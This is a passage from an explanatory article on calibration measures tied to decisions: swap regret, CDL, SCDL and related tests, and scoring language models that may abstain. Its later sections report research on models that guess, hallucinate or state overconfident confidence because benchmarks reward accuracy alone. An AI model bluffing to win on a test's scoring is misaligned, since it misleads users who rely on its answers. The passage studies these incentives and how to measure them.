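The curves cross at about 4% and 24%. If one curve were lower everywhere, the choice of weights wouldn't change which forecast scored better. Among the solar flare forecasts, for example, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's has a lower curve than the Korean agency's at every ratio, so it is better for any user. Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that for two calibrated forecasts, these curves cross as many times as the forecasts' receiver operating characteristic curves, which plot sensitivity against false alarms. Crossings in that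 plot are therefore a sign that the better model depends on the costs.

Dimitriadis and colleagues also split the average score into three parts:

score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Uncertainty is the score of a constant prediction equal to the base rate. Miscalibration is how much the score improves when the predictions are adjusted to match the observed frequencies without changing their order. For the melanoma model, the Brier score is 0 − 0.0100 + 0.0475 = 0.0375. The version that reports a third of each probability has a miscalibration of 0.0055 and a score of 0.0431.

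A curve also shows the thresholds at which that miscalibration does harm. About two thirds of the 0.0055 comes from the 20 patients whose true risk is 65% and whose reported risk is 22%. That error is harmless for a doctor with a threshold of 10%, who would refer these patients at either risk. The extra cost at that threshold comes entirely from the 20% group, and it appears on the plot as the gap between the Brier curve and the cost curve.

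Millard and colleagues prove that every Brier curve corresponds to exactly one decision curve, because net benefit is expected cost on another scale. The choice between the two plots depends mostly on which is easier to interpret for the task. A decision curve uses treating no one as its baseline and counts benefit in units of true positives, which suits a doctor deciding whether to use a model at all. A Brier curve uses perfect prediction as its baseline, which Millard and colleagues think is more natural for automating a task that people already do well, such as screening research articles for a review. The area under a Brier curve is also meaningful, but the area under a decision curve has no clear meaning unless the horizontal axis is stretched to match the weights. The same construction can score a language model's stated confidence when a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

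## Measuring miscalibration by the decisions it spoils

The miscalibration part of the Brier score averages harm over all users. A developer who publishes probabilities for strangers to act on may want the stronger assurance that no user loses much by taking them at face value. Since 2023, computer scientists have proposed several measures of this worst-case loss. A recurring difficulty is that the more users an assurance covers, the harder it is to check on a finite test set.

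### Swap regret

Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, illustrate the central idea with the decision to carry an umbrella. A forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on half of all days and 80% on the other half, and it rains at those rates. A walker carries an umbrella when the forecast is above 50%, and scores 1 for carrying it on a wet day or leaving it at home on a dry one, and 0 otherwise. The walker's average score is 0.8.

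*Swap regret* is the most the walker could have gained in hindsight by consistently replacing each action with another, for example by leaving the umbrella at home on every day he carried it. Always or never carrying it would have scored 0.5, and doing the opposite each day would have scored 0.2. These are all below his actual score, so his swap regret is zero.

Swap regret compares a user with someone who acts differently on the same forecasts, not with someone who has better forecasts. If the forecaster gave 50% every day, the walker would again have no swap regret, though the average score would be only 0.5. Like ECE, measures of this kind can't show whether a model is informative.

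A forecaster is calibrated exactly when no user has any swap regret, a result that Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra established in the 1990s. Calibration implies no swap regret because, if it rains on 20% of the days with a 20% forecast, the best action for a 20% chance of rain is also the best single action across those days, so replacing it with another wouldn't help. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) states as a theorem that trusting calibrated predictions is the optimal way to turn them into actions.

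For the other half, suppose it rains on a fraction r of the days when the forecaster says q. Take a user who must name a number between 0 and 1 and who loses the squared distance between that number and the outcome, 1 for rain and 0 for dry. A user who trusts the forecast names q. Naming r instead would have reduced the average daily loss by (q − r)², so this user has swap regret whenever q and r differ.

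A user with only two actions may lose nothing from miscalibration. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, describe a forecaster who says 40% on days when it rains 20% of the time and 60% on days when it rains 80% of the time. A walker who prepares for rain when the forecast is above 50% still makes the right choice every day, because the true frequencies fall on the same side of that threshold as the forecasts.

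Someone with a threshold of 30% would carry an umbrella every day, but would save 0.1 per day by leaving it at home on the 40% days. Swap regret doesn't count this loss, because replacing "carry" with "leave" would change the action on the 60% days too. Hu and Wu therefore let the user change the action separately for each forecast, which measures what the user would gain from recalibrated forecasts. They prove that the two definitions agree in the worst case, since some users, like the one who names a number, take a different action for every forecast.

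### U-calibration

*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) compares the user's payoff with the payoff from taking one fixed action every time. The user's *external regret* is how much more the best fixed action would have gained, and the *U-calibration error* is the largest external regret among all users whose payoffs stay within set limits. For a yes-or-no decision, the fixed actions are acting on everyone and acting on no one, so a positive external regret means that the model's decision curve lies below one of its two default lines.

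They introduced the measure because a forecaster can do well on one proper score and still lead some users to bad decisions. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0% chance of rain on half of all days and a 50% chance on the rest, and it rains on 10% of the first group and 50% of the second. The Brier score is 0.175, better than the 0.21 for forecasting the overall rate of 30% every day. But a user with a cost ratio of 0.05 would lose 0.060 per day relative to perfect foresight by following these forecasts, and only 0.035 by following the overall rate, because that user goes without an umbrella whenever the forecast is 0%, and it rains on 10% of those days.

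A calibrated forecaster has no U-calibration error, but a miscalibrated forecaster can also have none. In an example from Hu and Wu, the forecaster says 25% on half of the days, when it never rains, and 75% on the other half, when it always does. Users with thresholds between 25% and 75% make no mistakes. Everyone else takes the same action every day, just as they would if the forecast were always 50%. No user does worse than with any fixed action, so the U-calibration error is zero. Yet someone with a threshold of 20% carries an umbrella on every dry day and would gain 0.1 per day on average from recalibrated forecasts.

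### Calibration Decision Loss

Hu and Wu's *Calibration Decision Loss* (CDL) is the largest swap regret of any user who trusts the predictions, whatever actions the user can choose from. They limit payoffs to between 0 and 1, only to fix the scale. CDL is zero exactly when the predictions are calibrated, and it always lies between two functions of ECE:

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE.

The upper bound follows from the |p − c| result. If a model predicts q and the true frequency is r, only users whose threshold c lies between q and r lose anything, and they lose |r − c|, which is at most |r − q|. Averaged over all cases, the loss is at most ECE. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) proves this for users who lose c from one kind of error and 1 − c from the other. Payoffs between 0 and 1 allow larger losses. The walker with a 50% threshold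 loses a full point for either mistake, double the half point in the earlier convention, which accounts for the factor of two.

ECE can greatly overstate the harm to any one user. The melanoma clinic's altered model, which reports a third of each true risk, has an ECE of 0.033. The table lists which doctors each error misleads and the most any of them could lose.

| True risk | Reported risk | Patients | Cost ratios of the misled doctors | Largest loss per 1,000 patients |
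|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 600 | 0.3% to 1% | 4.0 |
| 5% | 1.7% | 300 | 1.7% to 5% | 10.0 |
| 20% | 6.7% | 80 | 6.7% to 20% | 10.7 |
| 65% | 21.7% | 20 | 21.7% to 65% | 8.7 |

The last column adds up to 33.3, which is the ECE per 1,000 patients. But the ranges don't overlap, so each doctor is affected by at most one of the four errors, and the worst-off doctor loses 10.7. Hu and Wu prove that CDL is at most twice the largest loss among users with only two actions. Here that puts CDL between 0.011 and 0.023, even after stretching the costs to fill the range from 0 to 1.

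Because the lower bound is ECE², CDL can be as small as 0.01 when ECE is 0.1. This gap helps a forecaster who makes daily predictions while an adversary picks the outcomes. Over T days, no method can guarantee that ECE shrinks faster than T^(−0.472), but Hu and Wu give one whose CDL shrinks like T^(−1/2), apart from a logarithmic factor. Roth and Shi (2024) had reached a similar rate in *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents*, but their bound grows with the number of actions available to the user. Perfect calibration is equivalent to zero swap regret, but getting close to zero swap regret is easier than getting close to zero ECE.

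### A change of one percentage point

On a test set with equal numbers of events and non-events, a forecaster who always says 0.50 has an ECE of zero. If the forecaster instead says 0.49 for every event and 0.51 for every non-event, each prediction moves by only 0.01, but ECE rises to 0.51. A user who acts when the prediction is above 0.5 now acts on every non-event and on none of the events, so every decision is wrong.

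Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, use a version of this example with predictions of 50.01% and 49.99%. They distinguish measures such as ECE and CDL, which can jump when predictions change slightly, as the user's decisions can, from measures that change only slightly in response. One measure of the second kind is the *distance from calibration*, the average amount the predictions would have to move to become calibrated. In the example with predictions of 0.49 and 0.51, it is at most 0.01. Another is the *smooth calibration error*, which adds up the errors with weights that can change only gradually from one prediction to the next, so that the errors at 0.49 and 0.51 nearly cancel.

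Their paper gives the upper bound on CDL as ECE, but their example shows that this is missing a factor of two. With forecasts of 50.01% and 49.99%, ECE is 0.50, and the walker scores 0 when recalibrated forecasts would let him score 1, a loss of twice the ECE.

Whether the jump is a flaw depends on what the measure is for. Rossellini and colleagues point out that when the distance from calibration was proposed, an example like this was used to argue that small changes in predictions shouldn't change a measure much. They draw the opposite conclusion, that a measure that stays small here hides a disaster for the user. Both arguments fit the example, since the forecaster is nearly calibrated but useless to anyone who takes its numbers literally when acting on them. A user who rounded the forecasts to the nearest tenth would be no worse off than before.

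### Why no measure can do both

Researchers call a measure *actionable* if a low value guarantees that users lose little, and *testable* if a finite sample gives a good estimate of it. Bairaktari and colleagues prove that no measure can be both testable and fully actionable for users who take predictions literally, even if the estimates only have to be good for calibrated models and with unlimited data.

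Their proof uses a perfectly calibrated model that spreads its predictions evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. Because no two cases in a test set get exactly the same probability, the user who names a number and loses the squared distance to the outcome could have swapped each prediction for the outcome that followed it, 0 or 1, and lost nothing. Every prediction was at least 1/3 away from its outcome, so the swap gains at least 1/9 per case. A measure that bounds every literal user's swap regret must therefore be at least 1/9 on the test set, however large the set is, although the model's true miscalibration is zero.

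A better estimator of the measure wouldn't help. Suppose a second model has the same spread of predictions, but a hidden rule fixes the outcome for each exact probability, so that the event always follows 0.4137 and never follows 0.4138. If events are as frequent around each probability as they are for the first model, a test set without repeated predictions can't distinguish the two models. Yet a user who chose a separate action for each exact probability could in principle have avoided every loss with the second model but not with the first.

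The clinic's original model does not have this problem because it gives only four probabilities, and the data contain at least 20 patients at each. Similarly, Rossellini and colleagues prove that a recalibration method can guarantee that ECE shrinks to zero as data accumulate only if its predictions fall mostly on a small number of values.

### Ways around the result

Every measure in use makes a compromise. Some limit how a user could have reinterpreted the predictions, and others require the user to blur the predictions before acting.

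Rossellini and colleagues consider only re-readings that keep the predictions in the same order. They argue that nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. Their *cutoff calibration error* compares the number of events the model predicts in a range of probabilities, such as 10% to 35%, with the number that occurred. The error is the largest difference over all possible ranges, divided by the total number of cases. A user whose errors cost c and 1 − c could save at most twice that amount by any re-reading that keeps the order.

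Order-preserving changes seem able to capture systematic over- or underconfidence, though Bairaktari and colleagues object that they can't. For example, changing 40% to 20% and 60% to 80% corrects underconfidence and keeps the order. But the cutoff error can be small even when predictions are far off, if they alternate between too high and too low. Suppose a model gives 100 different probabilities between 49% and 51%, each to 1% of cases. Numbered from lowest to highest, the odd-numbered ones are always followed by the event and the even-numbered ones never are. ECE is about 0.5, but the errors almost cancel within any range, so the cutoff error is below 0.01.

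For a yes-or-no decision, this gap matters little. Replacing "act" with "hold back" changes every case above the threshold, and those cases form a single range. Replacing "hold back" with "act" changes every case below it, which also form a single range. Neither change can reduce the user's loss by more than the cutoff error, so the swap regret of a user with two actions is at most twice that error, even when any swap is allowed. The alternating pattern would matter to someone who could learn a separate response to each exact probability, which would take a great deal of data.

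Rossellini and colleagues also simulated 100 data sets, fitted a logistic regression to 500 cases in each, and computed the losses of a user with a threshold of 0.35. When a model had a low cutoff error or a low ECE, the user had little to gain from reinterpreting its predictions. The distance from calibration was only loosely related to the user's losses. Rossellini and colleagues prove that isotonic regression, which recalibrates a model by fitting a rising step function, keeps the cutoff error low given enough data. Platt scaling, the kind of correction that Van Calster and colleagues made to ADNEX, can leave it high no matter how much data there is.

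*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) extends the approach to other families of re-readings. According to Bairaktari and colleagues, richer families require larger samples, and allowing every re-reading brings back the impossibility.

Hartline and colleagues instead change how users respond, by adding random noise to the predictions before anyone acts on them, a technique borrowed from data privacy. With enough noise, predictions of 0.49 and 0.51 produce nearly the same spread of noisy values, so the event happens about half the time at each noisy value and the reversal mostly disappears. If the distance from calibration is ε, the noisy predictions have a CDL of at most a constant times √ε. A distance of 0.01 therefore gives an upper bound on the order of 0.1.

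No method can improve on the square root. Bairaktari and colleagues give a simplified proof, shown here for a smooth calibration error of 0.01. One forecaster predicts 40% or 60% at random for an event whose true probability is 50%. Another always predicts 40%, which is almost exactly right. A user who acts when the probability is above about 47% should act on the first forecaster's 40% but not on the second's. The user doesn't know which forecaster made the prediction, so any response to "40%" will be wrong for one of them.

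Ordinary binned ECE still gives a valid guarantee if users round predictions the same way as the evaluator. When both round each prediction down to one of m evenly spaced values, the users' swap regret is at most twice the ECE of the rounded predictions. Rounding introduces an error of about 1/m, and chance variation in the observed frequencies adds about √(m/T) on a test set of T cases. The two errors balance when m is roughly the cube root of T. With 1,000 cases, that means about ten bins and an error of about 0.1 from each source.

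### Soft-Binned Calibration Decision Loss

Bairaktari and colleagues' own measure, *Soft-Binned Calibration Decision Loss* (SCDL), rounds each prediction at random to one of the two nearest grid points. On a grid of sixteenths, a prediction of 0.49 becomes 0.5 with probability 0.84 and 0.4375 with probability 0.16, which keeps the average at 0.49. For each gap between neighbouring grid points, one imagines a user whose threshold lies there and adds up how far the observed frequencies fall on the wrong side of the gap. The largest total is the loss for that grid. One repeats this for grids of 2, 4, 8 steps and so on, and keeps the grid for which the larger of the loss and the step size is smallest.

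For the forecaster who says 0.49 before events and 0.51 before non-events, the best grid has 16 steps. The loss is 0.075 and the step size is 0.0625, so SCDL is 0.075. The walker who rounds the forecasts to this grid and then acts at 0.5 or above is right 42% of the time, whereas he was wrong every time when he took the forecasts literally. His swap regret is 0.16, below the guaranteed maximum of 0.275 (twice the loss plus twice the step size).

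A decision-based measure has an advantage over binned ECE because it counts fewer chance errors. With 10,000 cases in 100 bins, chance alone shifts a typical bin's observed frequency by something like 0.1, and ECE includes every bin. A user with a given threshold is harmed only by errors in the bins near it, so for a calibrated model, the chance error in a decision-based measure is closer to 0.01.

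The table compares the measures by what they guarantee and by how fast the estimation error shrinks on a calibrated model.

| Measure | Users it protects | Estimation error with T cases | Growth in test set that halves the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDL | all who take predictions literally | does not shrink | none suffices |
| Cutoff calibration error | those who would only re-read predictions in order | T^(−1/2) | 4 times |
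| Square root of smooth calibration error | all who add noise first | T^(−1/4) | 16 times |
| Binned ECE | all who round to the bins | T^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| SCDL | all who round at random | T^(−1/2) × log T | 5 to 6 times, from 10,000 cases |

Bairaktari and colleagues prove that no such measure can shrink faster than T^(−1/2), because even when the forecast for a fair coin is 50%, the share of heads in T tosses typically differs from one half by about that much. They also show that no power of the cutoff error can give full protection and shrink faster than T^(−1/3). ChatGPT Pro found the proof of this second result, and they checked it.

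These rates leave out constant factors, so an evaluator can't use them to tell which measure is best at a given sample size. If every constant were 1 and the logarithm natural, SCDL's rate would be better than binned ECE's only above about 24 million cases. The experiments are more informative, but their results are mixed.

In the first experiment, Bairaktari and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to simulated data and estimated each measure from 1,000 cases. The setting α controls how badly a logistic curve fits the data, from 0 (a good fit) to 1 (a U-shaped pattern the curve can't follow). The table gives the average estimate and its standard deviation.

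| Measure | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth calibration error | 0.021 ± 0.014 | 0.028 ± 0.013 | 0.027 ± 0.016 | 0.025 ± 0.016 |
| Cutoff calibration error | 0.030 ± 0.012 | 0.068 ± 0.016 | 0.110 ± 0.016 | 0.136 ± 0.015 |
| Binned ECE | 0.043 ± 0.011 | 0.117 ± 0.015 | 0.140 ± 0.054 | 0.064 ± 0.065 |
| SCDL | 0.016 ± 0.003 | 0.036 ± 0.006 | 0.080 ± 0.014 | 0.076 ± 0.034 |

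SCDL has the smallest standard deviation in three of the four settings, but its values are also smaller than those of the cutoff error. Relative to its size, SCDL varies less than the cutoff error when the model fits well and more when the model fits badly. Binned ECE is the least stable for the two worst-fitting models.

The second experiment compared each measure with the swap regret of a user with a threshold of 0.35, over 200 random values of α. All the measures except the smooth calibration error tracked the user's losses closely. Bairaktari and colleagues then reversed the model's predictions, turning each p into 1 − p. The cutoff error still bounded the losses but no longer tracked them, and SCDL tracked them moderately well. Plain ECE tracked them better than either. The test puts SCDL at a disadvantage, because the user took predictions literally and SCDL's guarantee is for users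 who round. The test is also artificial, because a reversed model would have an AUC below 0.5, which any developer would notice.

*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (September 2026) proposes a newer metric, rankECE, and argues that it is both testable and actionable. Because of the impossibility result, its guarantee can't extend to every user who takes the predictions literally.

### When the costs are known

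These guarantees are least useful to people with low thresholds. A user who loses c by acting needlessly and 1 − c by failing to act when needed can act on everyone and lose at most c per case. If c is 0.02, a guarantee that miscalibration adds a loss of at most 0.05 per case is no help. Rounding predictions to the nearest tenth would also erase the distinction between 1% and 4%, on which the decision depends. Such a user would do better to estimate the loss at their own threshold, for instance from the gap between the two net benefit curves that Millard and colleagues recommend plotting. At the clinic's cost ratio of 0.1, the model that reports a third of each risk loses 8 per 1,000 patients, somewhat less than the worst case of 10.7.

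*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) introduced *decision calibration*, a middle ground between calibrating for one known user and calibrating for all possible users. The forecaster chooses and publishes a set of loss functions, and users check whether theirs is included. The predictions are decision-calibrated for that set if every such user can correctly calculate a decision rule's average loss from the predictions alone, and no rule suited to another loss function in the set would give the user a lower average loss than the rule suited to their own. Both conditions hold only on average over the population, so they guarantee nothing about an individual patient.

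For yes-or-no decisions with cost ratios from 5% to 20%, the definition requires the predicted number of events to match the actual number both above and below every threshold in that range. Suppose the clinic's model gave 30% to the 80 patients whose true risk is 20%, and 25% to the 20 patients whose true risk is 65%. Every doctor with a threshold in the range would refer all 100 patients and correctly expect 29 melanomas, although the individual risks are badly wrong and in the wrong order. The predictions would still mislead a patient who asked for their own risk, or a surgeon with a threshold of 27%.

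*Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) proves that for yes-or-no outcomes, decision calibration for every cost ratio from 0 to 1 is the same as the stricter requirement of ordinary calibration. Decision calibration for a smaller set of cost ratios helps most when the outcome has many categories, where full calibration needs far more data, or when the forecaster knows roughly who the users are. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) extends decision calibration to users such as risk-averse investors, for whom a large loss is more than proportionally bad. The extension matters for predictions of amounts, since for a yes-or-no event a cost ratio based on utilities already covers such users.

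A user who knows the costs but not how the probabilities are off can also adjust the cutoff, as the earlier rule for a known limit on the largest calibration error does. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* has a second rule for a known limit on ECE. When that limit is larger than c, the cutoff becomes

1 + limit − limit/c,

or the lowest possible prediction if that is higher. With c = 0.1 and an ECE of up to 0.105, the doctor should refer from 5.5%, where the rule for the largest error gives 9.5%. Once ECE could exceed about 0.11, the doctor should refer practically everyone. The cutoff falls so fast because a limit on the average error still allows a very large error for a small group of patients.

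Rothblum and Yona, who derived both rules, tried them on 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injury, 23% of whom died within six months. Adjusting the cutoff this way improved net benefit when they trained the model on a small share of the data, but made decisions worse when they used more training data and assumed a large error. The rule for the largest error often made decisions worse even when they used the model's actual largest error. That error came from the few patients with high predicted risks, but the rule also moved the cutoff for low risks, where the model was working well.

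The adjustment helped patients who had been short of oxygen before or at admission most. A model trained without that information gave them much less accurate probabilities, and at some thresholds using the model was worse for them than having no model. Assuming an ECE of up to 0.2 removed nearly all of this harm. A hospital with enough outcomes from such a group could instead recalibrate the model for them, which would correct the errors in their actual direction. The cautious cutoff is for use before those outcomes are available, and it works only if someone has a fair idea of how large the errors might be.

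## Scoring language models that can answer or abstain

A language model that answers questions can also decline to, for example by replying "I don't know". The threshold rule covers this choice too. The action is giving an answer, and the event is that the answer is correct. A wrong answer is then a false alarm, and withholding an answer that would have been right is a false reassurance. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points, and *abstaining* (declining to answer) earns 0. Compared with abstaining, a wrong answer costs λ. Abstaining when the answer would have been right costs 1. The cost ratio is therefore

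c = λ/(1+λ),

and the model should answer when its chance of being right is at least c.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. This sets both λ and the threshold to zero, so a model gets its best expected score by always guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves this for any beliefs a model might have about the right answer. At least one plausible answer has some chance of being correct, so giving it has a positive expected score, while abstaining scores zero.

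"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) examined ten widely used tests from four leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields). The exception, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real user chats from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors, so a bluff may still score higher than "I don't know".

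*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column, calculated from the other three, subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Average score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −0.56 |
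| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −0.05 |

Accuracy favours o4-mini, which gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. Any penalty above about 0.08 points per error would reverse the ranking.

Kalai and colleagues use this to explain why language models still *hallucinate*, or produce plausible falsehoods. Part of the problem arises early in training, when a model learns to predict text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model at that stage to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to abstain on such questions, but developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by accuracy, which favors guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the work, adds that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer. The incentive to guess follows mathematically,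 but how much of the hallucination in current models it explains is less clear, because the experiments compare ways of scoring finished models, not ways of training them.

Reporting a calibration score beside accuracy, as Humanity's Last Exam does, doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could answer every question wrongly with 0% stated confidence and have no calibration error. A model that answered every question correctly with 0% stated confidence would have the worst possible calibration error.

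### Stating the penalty in the question

Some Indian entrance exams deduct points for errors, as the American SAT used to. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question, along with the confidence above which answering is better than abstaining. For a confidence target t, the penalty is t/(1−t), so a model loses 1 point per error at a 50% target, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The 2025 paper prints 2 points for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) When there is no penalty, the model is instructed to make its best guess. The *Nature* version calls such tests *open-rubric* evaluations.

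If a test doesn't disclose the penalty, a model has to settle on some habit of abstaining, and which model scores best depends on the penalty the test's designers happened to choose. If the question states the penalty, the best policy is always to answer when the chance of being right exceeds the stated target. The 2025 paper calls following this policy *behavioral calibration*. An evaluator can check it by comparing correct and wrong answers at several targets, without asking the model for a probability.

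The same rule can take the form of a reward. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0, and abstaining earns t. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1−t gives 1, −t/(1−t) and 0, which are the penalty scores again. The average penalty score is

share answered correctly − share answered wrongly × t/(1−t),

which is net benefit at threshold t. An open-rubric test with several penalties therefore measures several points on a decision curve.

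In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether stating the rubric would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice, gives the first answer if it judges that the two agree, and otherwise abstains. The table shows the average score without and with the safeguard.

| Model | Accuracy, no rubric stated | Accuracy, told to guess | Score, told λ = 1 |
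|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.14, 0.17 |

The safeguard lowers every model's ordinary accuracy, although it reduces errors. When models are told the scoring rubric, the safeguard improves the score in every column. The middle column is weaker evidence, because abstaining has no benefit there and the researchers used a different procedure that picks the better of the two answers. Much of the gain comes from the penalty itself, since GPT-5 still improved from 0.05 to 0.28 with the safeguard when it was scored with λ = 1 but not told about the penalty.

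Stating the rubric mainly lets one model do well under different scoring rules. Without the safeguard, telling models about the 1-point penalty raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and reached 21.8% accuracy, ahead of o4-mini at 20.2%. Only about 9% of its extra answers were right, so withholding them was the better choice whenever a wrong answer lost more than about 0.1 points.

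At penalties of 3 and 9 points, though, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. In ordinary use, a model has to infer that a wrong guess about an acronym matters less than one about how many people a lift can carry, and an open-rubric test doesn't measure this ability. Their three categories also leave out hedged replies such as "I would guess 1912".

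### The Behavioral Alignment Score

A test with one stated penalty evaluates a model for one kind of user. Alternatively, a test can ask the model how confident it is and let each user decide whether to rely on the answer. For this approach, *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, April 2026) proposes the *Behavioral Alignment Score*, which averages the penalty score over users whose thresholds t are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

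Suppose the model states confidence s. Every user with t up to s accepts the answer, and the rest ignore it and get 0. If the answer is correct, each user who accepts it gains 1, so the average is

∫₀ˢ 1 dt = s.

If it is wrong, each of them loses t/(1−t). Since t/(1−t) = 1/(1−t) − 1, the average is

−∫₀ˢ t/(1−t) dt = s + ln(1−s).

A correct answer at 90% confidence therefore earns 0.9, and a wrong one loses 1.40. At 99% a wrong answer loses 3.62.

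To see that honesty is the best policy, let p be the true chance that the answer is correct. The expected score is

ps + (1−p)(s + ln(1−s)) = s + (1−p) ln(1−s),

and its slope is

1 − (1−p)/(1−s) = (p−s)/(1−s).

The slope is positive when s is below p and negative when s is above p, so the score peaks at s = p. If an answer has a 90% chance of being right, stating 90% earns 0.67 on average, stating 80% earns 0.64, and stating 99% earns 0.53.

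The score is also the area under a decision curve, because the average penalty score at threshold t is net benefit and the score integrates this average over all thresholds. In an invented quiz of 100 questions, one model is 90% sure of 40 answers, 36 of which are right, and 30% sure of the other 60, 18 of which are right. A second model, for comparison, gives the same answers but states 99% confidence in all of them.

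| Threshold t | Penalty per error | Net benefit, honest confidence | Net benefit, always 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 75% | 3 | 0.24 | −0.84 |
| 90% | 9 | 0 | −3.60 |
| 95% | 19 | 0 | −8.20 |

The areas under the two curves are 0.30 and −1.13, and the formulas for single answers give the same values. A model that stated 0% every time would score 0, since nobody would use its answers.

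Users with thresholds above 90% account for −0.97 of the −1.13. Like any average of net benefit, the score weights users by 1/(1−c), which reaches 100 at a threshold of 99%. This weighting suits a medical reference tool better than a brainstorming aid. Wu and colleagues allow other weights, and an evaluator who knows the plausible range of thresholds can average over only that range, as the limited Brier score does.

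The Behavioral Alignment Score, the Brier score and log loss are all average losses over users, as every proper score is, and differ only in their weights. Wu and colleagues instead present their score as different in kind, and list the other two as having no decision-theoretic derivation. Log loss's weight, 1/(c(1−c)), equals 1/(1−c) + 1/c, so log loss is the loss version of their score plus its mirror image, which penalises underconfidence as harshly as their score penalises overconfidence. They are right, though, that their score is asymmetric. If one model states 99.9% for one right and one wrong answer, and another states 0.1% for both, log loss is 3.45 for each model. The Behavioral Alignment Score is −2.45 for the first and almost exactly 0 for the second, because a user who ignores an underconfident model loses only the answers it would have got right.

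### What the score shows on twelve models

Wu and colleagues tested twelve models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on SimpleQA, MedQA (medical exam questions) and AIME (a mathematics competition). Each model gave its answer and confidence together. All twelve had positive scores on MedQA, from 0.39 to 0.76, and negative scores on SimpleQA, from −0.48 for DeepSeek-R1 to −3.86 for GPT-4o-mini. Averaged over all thresholds, users would have done better on SimpleQA if the models had always stated 0% confidence, although users with very low thresholds could still gain from the answers. Scores on AIME ranged from 0.57 for GPT-oss to −6.52 for Phi-4.

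Some pairs of models on SimpleQA show how far the score can differ from ECE.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Behavioral Alignment Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4% | 68.1% | −2.97 |
| Mistral Medium | 20.2% | 68.8% | −1.26 |
| Mistral Small | 10.9% | 82.6% | −1.63 |

Llama and Mistral Medium have nearly the same accuracy and ECE, and rank their answers about equally well. But Llama gave more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 100%, and those errors dominate the score. Mistral Small is less accurate than Llama and has a worse ECE, yet a user with a randomly chosen threshold would lose less by relying on it.

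The scores of overconfident models depend partly on where confidence is capped. A wrong answer at 100% confidence would have an infinite penalty, so Wu and colleagues cap confidence at 99.99%, where an error loses 8.21 points. With a cap of 99.9%, it would lose 5.91. Phi-4's score of −6.52 is close to the worst that the cap allows, and the gap between the scores of two very overconfident models depends as much on the cap as on the models.

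Asking for three candidate answers with a probability for each, and keeping the most likely one, raised Llama's score from −2.97 to −0.25 with little change in accuracy. Recalibrating on 1,000 separate questions helped more, cutting Llama's ECE from 68% to 1.5% and raising its score to 0.024. For GPT-oss-120B, recalibrating on 50 questions was enough to raise the score to about zero.

These recalibrated scores are less impressive than the drop in ECE suggests. A model that was right 19.4% of the time and stated 19.4% confidence for every answer would score 0.020, about the same as recalibrated Llama. Recalibration stopped the harm from overconfidence, but the recalibrated confidences hardly separated Llama's right answers from its wrong ones, so a user gained almost nothing over ignoring the model.

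### Do models act on a stated penalty?

A model might state a sensible confidence and still fail to use it when deciding whether to answer. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, January 2026) tested this with a framework called RiskEval. The prompt stated that a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points, and the reply "ABSTAIN" earned 0, with λ as high as 100. Models also had to state their confidence, and to work out for themselves the threshold above which answering has a higher expected score than abstaining. That threshold is 91% at λ = 10 and 99% at λ = 100.

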